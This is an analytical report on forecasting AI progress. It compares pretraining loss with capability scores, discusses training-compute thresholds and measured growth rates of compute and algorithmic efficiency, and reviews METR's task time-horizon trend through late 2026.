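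Pretraining loss cannot capture the effects of reinforcement learning or of letting a model write out its working. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and the test only has the model predict fixed text one token at a time.

Comparing the losses of the two companies' models with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows how much this matters. 机器之心 reported these figures.

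| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the more awkward case for anyone who forecasts from loss, because it predicts text better than o3 and is clearly less able. (Scores for the two companies' models are only roughly comparable, since Anthropic tested its own in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as sold to the public.)

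Loss can also rank models wrongly for a reason unrelated to reinforcement learning. Suppose two models each choose between two words ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 51% every time, so it is always right, but its loss is 0.67. The second gives the right word 99% nine times and 40% once, so it makes one mistake, but its loss is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that selecting models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, does not always pick the more accurate one.

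With one small exception, ability still rises as loss falls among the 2026 Claude models, which had broadly similar training after pretraining. From Fable 5 to the November internal model, loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by more than 16 points. OpenAI also found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. So loss seems to track what a model can do without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning determine how much more it can do.

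No scaling law specifies how much ability improves for a given drop in loss, and that relationship has changed over time. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before, without an equal acceleration in their ability scores. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on Pachocki's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is also a fair criticism of the models in this report. The Direct Approach did give one such threshold, but it is far below the losses at which useful abilities have appeared.

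The curves may also become less reliable. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits for loss and not to go below them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of a run, because customers don't choose models by their loss. If such limits are adopted, later points on these charts will partly reflect developers' incentive to stay above them.

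### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan's post also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that growth in ability has come mostly from better algorithms, so much so that total training compute is a much worse guide to ability than loss is. Kaplan added that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. McCandlish, also an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media. Kaplan and McCandlish both helped write the 2020 scaling laws, and they now lead the case against judging models by their compute.

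The statement covers "most" models from one company. In a thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, partly from the prices Anthropic charges, and has since halved the estimate of the chips involved. A FLOP figure also depends on the precision of the operations. Nesov's counted 8-bit operations, which chips perform faster than the more precise 16-bit ones. Anthropic may not be typical either. McCandlish thinks that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though Anthropic cannot see their data.

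Even so, the disclosure is a serious problem for models that measure progress by the largest training run. The Direct Approach started from 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Alexander reports, the largest run of 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least eleven times what most of that year's Claude models used.

Faster algorithmic progress may well have made up for the shortfall in physical compute. To reach the same effective compute with 10²⁶ FLOP, algorithms would have had to improve about 300-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold at a threefold yearly rate. But if the only evidence for the 300-fold figure is how good the models turned out to be, the algorithm term is whatever number makes the equation balance, and no result could contradict the equation. A real test requires measuring algorithmic progress independently of the models that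 the equation is supposed to predict.

The threshold side of the inequality, T, has a related weakness. Epoch AI derived T from pretraining loss, but o3 shows that a developer can make a model considerably more capable without lowering that loss, so T is too high. This is consistent with Epoch AI's description of T as an upper bound, but it also means that the central dates depend on pretraining loss, which developers have partly stopped relying on.

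Legislators, like the forecasters, use training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for it to be lowered to 10²⁵.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

Compute still matters. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Laboratories have kept buying it. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about fourfold growth a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is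 increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A single training run now uses a small part of OpenAI's compute. In late 2025 the company's chips were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. At a third of that speed, a plausible rate for a large job, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, and a run ten times larger in less than three weeks. The rest of the compute goes to experiments, training runs that never become products, and answering users, which has taken more FLOP per question since models began to reason at length. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that the final training runs of its released models took only a minority of the research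 and development spending.

This points to a structural flaw in the simpler models. The Direct Approach assumes that algorithmic progress follows a trend that doesn't depend on how much compute a laboratory has. But if researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, algorithmic progress depends on total compute. A slowdown in chip purchases would then slow AI progress in two ways, first through smaller training runs and later through slower improvement in methods, but the equation includes only the smaller runs. Conversely, a laboratory with a rapidly growing stock of chips can keep improving its models while its largest run stays the same size, which is roughly what Anthropic describes.

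Outsiders can't yet tell how strong this dependence is, because laboratories rarely publish how they split their chips between training, experiments and users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publicly report how they allocate compute, what share of research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI's actions.

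## How fast spending, chips and algorithms improve

The models use the yearly growth in effective compute to convert a compute requirement into a date. That growth is the product of the growth in four factors: spending on chips for the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, the length of the run, and algorithmic efficiency. The first three determine the growth in physical compute. Cotra and Davidson assumed values for three of the four. Researchers have since measured all four, some better than others.

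### Assumed and measured growth

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective compares the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson assumed with the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. The assumed 3.6 includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for physical compute. Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone is, by coincidence, also 3.6. Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model uses a different pair of totals, 2.5 and 12.

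| Yearly factor | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI | Davidson's online model, default settings | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and price together | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | not separated |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.4 | left out | not separated |
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |
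| Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 | 12 | 30 | 11 |

The first two columns come from Alexander's comparison, with the 2.8 and 2.6 calculated by division. They support his remark that the forecasters were close on spending and price.

The 2.5-fold yearly growth comes from the default settings of Davidson's online model. There, the share of world output that goes to chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for training grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%. Together these raise physical compute about 1.9-fold a year, and slowly improving chips add a little more. Research inputs for software grow about 19% a year, and each doubling of inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so software improves about 1.24-fold a year. Growth is slower than Alexander's 3.6 mainly because physical compute grows more slowly.

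The figures of 12 and 10.7 both use the threefold rate for algorithms but differ in how fast physical compute grows. The re-run used an estimate of four- to fivefold a year for the largest runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models. To get threefold software growth from Davidson's equations, Crox kept the exponent of 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. The faster growth rates explain about half of the change in the model's predicted date, and the rest comes from a new guess about how much research AI could already automate.

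GPT-3's training run was roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range of requirements. Closing a gap of that size takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, at the assumed growth factor of 3.6 a year, and about 12 years at the measured one. Correcting only the annual factor for algorithms, from 1.3 to 3.0, shortens the 22 years to 13, and correcting only the factor for physical compute, from 2.8 to 3.6, shortens them to 18. The times implied by the two measured totals differ by a few months, while those implied by the two assumed totals differ by more than eight years, because a given change in the rate matters more when growth is slow.

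A 22-year wait from 2020 ends in 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Cotra assumed that growth would slow. Her default settings had the most expensive run of 2025 costing $1 billion, with spending on the most expensive run doubling every two years from then on. With compute prices and algorithms each improving about 1.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year until spending reached its ceiling in the early 2040s, and about 1.8-fold a year after that. A single yearly factor is a convenient summary, but it overstates later growth.

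*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong reply to the retrospective, objects that estimating the compute needed for AGI is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither the corrected rate nor any other measurement of growth can answer this objection, because the 12-year figure takes the size of the gap as given.

### The factor that will run out

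Physical compute grew faster than the forecasters expected almost entirely because training runs got longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time taken to train a frontier language model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Training runs can't keep lengthening for long. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. One drawback of a long run is that algorithms improve in the meantime. If they improve threefold a year, a developer who starts nine months later begins with methods more than twice as efficient. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, physical compute would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and effective compute 7.7-fold instead of 10.7-fold.

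Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and data centres are growing fast enough to allow it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It is less clear whether developers want larger training runs, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

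The price of computation is the steadiest of the four factors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Cotra's doubling time of two and a half years is equivalent to 1.3-fold a year. Over a decade, the two rates differ by 0.6 orders of magnitude, compared with an error of 3.6 for algorithms.

### How Cotra arrived at 1.3

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, at labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which works out as a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

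Two other pieces of evidence gave similar rates. Commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems had halved its running time on fixed hardware every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano read an older survey of six fields as suggesting halvings every 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She also reasoned that such a model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here, and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

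Her adjustment explains less than half of the error. With the unadjusted 1.7 and her assumed growth in physical compute, twelve orders of magnitude would take 18 years instead of 22, and getting down to 13 years requires a different measurement.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains a flaw in Hernandez and Brown's estimate that algorithms for ImageNet became 1.7 times as efficient each year. The result depends heavily on the level of performance the test requires. An early model can reach a low level with a modest amount of extra computation, so better algorithms appear to save little. If the level is high, the early model might need an enormous amount of computation or never get there, and almost all the improvement appears to come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's score, which was an easy level by 2019. When Erdil and Besiroglu measured progress on ImageNet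 in 2022, they found that the computation needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Their 95% interval, four to 25 months, includes the older estimate.

The high level is the relevant one for a model meant to predict the first transformative AI, so Alexander says that Cotra measured an easy task when she needed a hard one. Her first reason for caution still has some force. Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and any measurement that relies on benchmark scores will count some of that as progress.

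### Measuring a rate that nobody observes

The 3.0 in the measured column is itself an estimate. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They began with Hoffmann's scaling law and replaced N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens, with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (year − base year)), and likewise for D

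The fitted growth rates measure how many fewer parameters and tokens a later model needs to reach the same loss. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months.

This method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed to reach a given capability. The algorithmic gains they all shared came to only 7.5-fold over a period when frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Shared algorithms therefore supplied less than a fifth of the progress at the frontier, measured in orders of magnitude, whereas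 Epoch AI's figures of 3.6 and 3.0 imply nearly half.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale they modelled ability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the ability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about sixfold.

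The weakest part of the estimate is the value of k. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe. They found three usable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. A smaller k means that compute accounts for less of the observed improvement and algorithms for more. Because the formula divides by k inside an exponential, small differences in k change the result a lot, and the full range of estimates runs from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. They also got a higher rate, about ninefold a year, when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable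 ones.

Another approach uses the prices companies charge for running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, measures how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell for open-weight models (models that anyone can download), then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the remaining price decline was 3.2-fold a year. This measures the cost of running a model rather than training it, so its agreement with the 2024 estimate is weaker support than it looks.

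### The dispute over catching up

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The range reflects different ways of averaging those lines. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it includes improvements made after pretraining.

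Critics argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had distorted the trend lines by using a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms, which made later models look efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critics conceded that point but still thought the method unreliable, because individual lines gave rates from 1.2-fold to more than 10,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives an example of how such extreme rates arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that is a fivefold improvement every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

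One critic took Scher's data at face value and predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher also thought this quite likely, but they disagreed about what it would mean.

Catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a leading model's abilities falls. Much of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match its best model with much less compute, but not to train a model that performs as if it had used 10²⁷ FLOP. Forecasts of when the first system will reach a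 threshold need the rate of progress at the frontier, which the figure of 60-fold a year doesn't estimate.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly gain | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 1.7 | 15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Score on ImageNet, harder levels | 2.5 | 13 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss | 3 | 12 |
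| *The Price of Progress* | Score on science questions, at run time | 3.2 | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark ability | 6 | 9 |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's essay | Ability, counting all training compute | 10 | 8 |
| MIRI | Ability that another model already had | 16 to 60 | 5 to 7 |

The last column combines each rate with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute. The bottom row is only for comparison, because catch-up progress doesn't belong in that equation.

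Ho gives an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold for his best guess, and admits that the guess might change from day to day. He prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because better data may account for most of the progress, as Patel and Han's small experiments also suggest.

The disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress affects both the forecast date and the conversion of today's compute to 2020 efficiency. At threefold progress a year, the largest training run of 2025 is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, just past the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. At tenfold, it is equivalent to 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the median of the short-horizon anchor.

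### Gains that grow with scale

Every rate in the table is based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible.

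The study began with ablations, which remove one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. On small models, most of the components that researchers had added since 2017 saved less than a factor of two each. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to 76-fold. That left a gap of about 290-fold.

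Comparing whole designs at several sizes closed most of the gap. Before 2017 the standard network for text was the LSTM, which reads one token after another. Its replacement, the Transformer, underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at increasing scale and found that the Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2017, the reduction is about 77-fold. At the compute used in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 352-fold reduction.

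The pattern follows if the old design's loss, above its floor, falls with compute C as C^−p and the new design's as C^−q, with q larger than p. The compute saved by switching then grows as C^(1 − p/q), so it rises as developers scale up. Moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's gives another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale, which also grows with compute. The remaining improvements, which work equally well at any size, give only a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years. In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, with 88% of it (in orders of magnitude) from the two changes that depend on scale. Other papers quote 6,930-fold from an earlier version.

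The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline model. If developers train a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and invent nothing new, the models' efficiency appears to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though they stay exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, points out that if ability depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, then a 1% gain in either must raise ability equally. If algorithms help more at larger scale, the two effects can differ, and existing data on compute and ability measure only the effect of compute. The simple product can still fit the past well as long as compute and algorithms both keep growing, but it fails when one of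 them stops. If physical compute stopped growing, a model that assumes algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute would still have effective compute tripling every year. If nearly all the gains depended on scale, as in Gundlach's reconstruction, effective compute would grow only about 1.1-fold a year.

The truth may be less extreme. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less for the LSTMs, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate over four or more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain if the slope difference is 25% larger or smaller, but nobody has run the comparison anywhere near frontier size. Their study included no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning, which has mattered a great deal since 2024. Ho also points out that models improved over the preceding year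 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than gains that need scale would. Anthropic's recent models are another example.

### Why the published range missed the dates now discussed

Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. The width of her distribution was misleading, because she spread the compute requirement over more than thirteen orders of magnitude but entered each growth rate as a single value. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said the model was overconfident because variables such as algorithmic efficiency were fixed numbers rather than distributions. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

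An error in a growth rate compounds. If Cotra had assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute she expected to be available in 2030 would have been 3.6 orders of magnitude larger. That is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight. Her uncertainty about how much compute is required could not offset the error, because the error shifted every point in the distribution by the same amount.

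Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term, but that depends on the distribution. Cotra's own range for the halving time was two to three years. The twelve-order calculation gives 20 years at one end of that range and 22 at the other, so an analysis based on it would have shown that algorithmic progress hardly mattered. Even the fastest rate in her evidence, a halving every 13 months, gives about 17 years.

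Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) did better on the rate of algorithmic progress. It uses a central value of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, taken from Erdil and Besiroglu, and an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, or 1.8- to 6-fold a year. That interval contains most of the later estimates for the frontier. A further multiplier allows for the possibility that progress towards transformative models differs from progress in image recognition. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in 9 years at the top of the interval and 15 years at the bottom.

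*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does the kind of formal analysis Alexander wanted on a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. Tadepalli drew six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and calculated how much knowing particular inputs exactly would reduce the variation in the outcome. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would reduce it by 45%, and knowing the other five inputs together would reduce it by 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

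Tadepalli combined four estimates of this rate. The estimates from run-time prices, language models (2024) and ImageNet lie between 2.5- and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, the small part of Gundlach's gain that doesn't depend on scale, is 1.09-fold. The 45% reflects how wide a range Tadepalli allowed, so a different choice of sources would change it. The price data get half the weight, but they cover only open-weight models over about a year and a half.

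## How long a task AI can finish, and where that trend leads

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures output, whereas effective compute is an input, and its growth of about tenfold a year doesn't show which work AI can take over. METR publishes the standard time-horizon series, and forecasters can extend it without first estimating how much compute human-level AI needs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

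### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR gives each AI model a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. For most of them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it also pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the same work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The AI makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

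log(p / (1 − p)) = s × log(h / t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, s is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/s).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These give s of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 27% chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

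The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI takes, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on each two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

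Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate is 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then 32% of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's ratio was 18%, so Ord's rule would overstate its reliability on short tasks. On either curve, the tasks people can trust an AI to finish unsupervised are far shorter than its 50% horizon.

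### The 2026 revision, and a test without enough hard tasks

Kwa and colleagues reported that the length of task AI can finish doubles about every seven months, and said the trend might have sped up since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by then. GPT-5 fell well short, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not dramatically.

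In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and dropping 15 that were confusing, broken or easy to cheat on. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
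| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The slope steepened partly because the revised tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

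The error bars are wide and have widened. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised test, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval widens because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. If an AI succeeds on most of the longest tasks, that crossing lies beyond the data, and a small change in a few results moves it a long way.

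METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged test "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further revision of its test, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Most of the human times in the new test are estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive.

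Errors in the human completion times affect METR's estimates of time horizons more than its estimate of how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The trend would be steeper than estimated if METR assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, because the recorded times would then understate how hard the long tasks are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

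### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the break in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's horizons, which it dates to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the record on the index was 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025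 as before.

The size of the 2024 acceleration is uncertain because the early scores are uncertain. The interval around GPT-4's score of 125.8 is 18 points wide, compared with seven points for Gemini 3 Pro. Measuring between single models gives a much bigger acceleration than Epoch AI's fit does. Scores rose by less than nine points in the 25 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by almost 27 points in the 19 months from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro.

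Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. A claim of acceleration needs a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and no measure of AI ability has one. A five-point gain on the index between 2022 and 2024 might have been a bigger advance than a ten-point gain since.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, suggests that hours, which look like a better unit, have the same problem. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase. Frontier models crossed the easier range between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour. The trend steepened during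 that period, so some of the steepening may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress. The tasks can't explain all of it, because horizons have kept growing as fast or nearly as fast on much longer tasks.

### Extending the line at a constant rate

The simplest forecast assumes a constant doubling time. In January 2026, a forecaster could have started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes and used any of METR's three fitted doubling times. For 20 November 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives 19 hours, 131 days gives 36 hours and 89 days gives 89 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was a working week, or about 40 hours, so the 131-day forecast was closest. The 196-day rate, the seven-month trend that most people still quoted, gave about half the actual figure.

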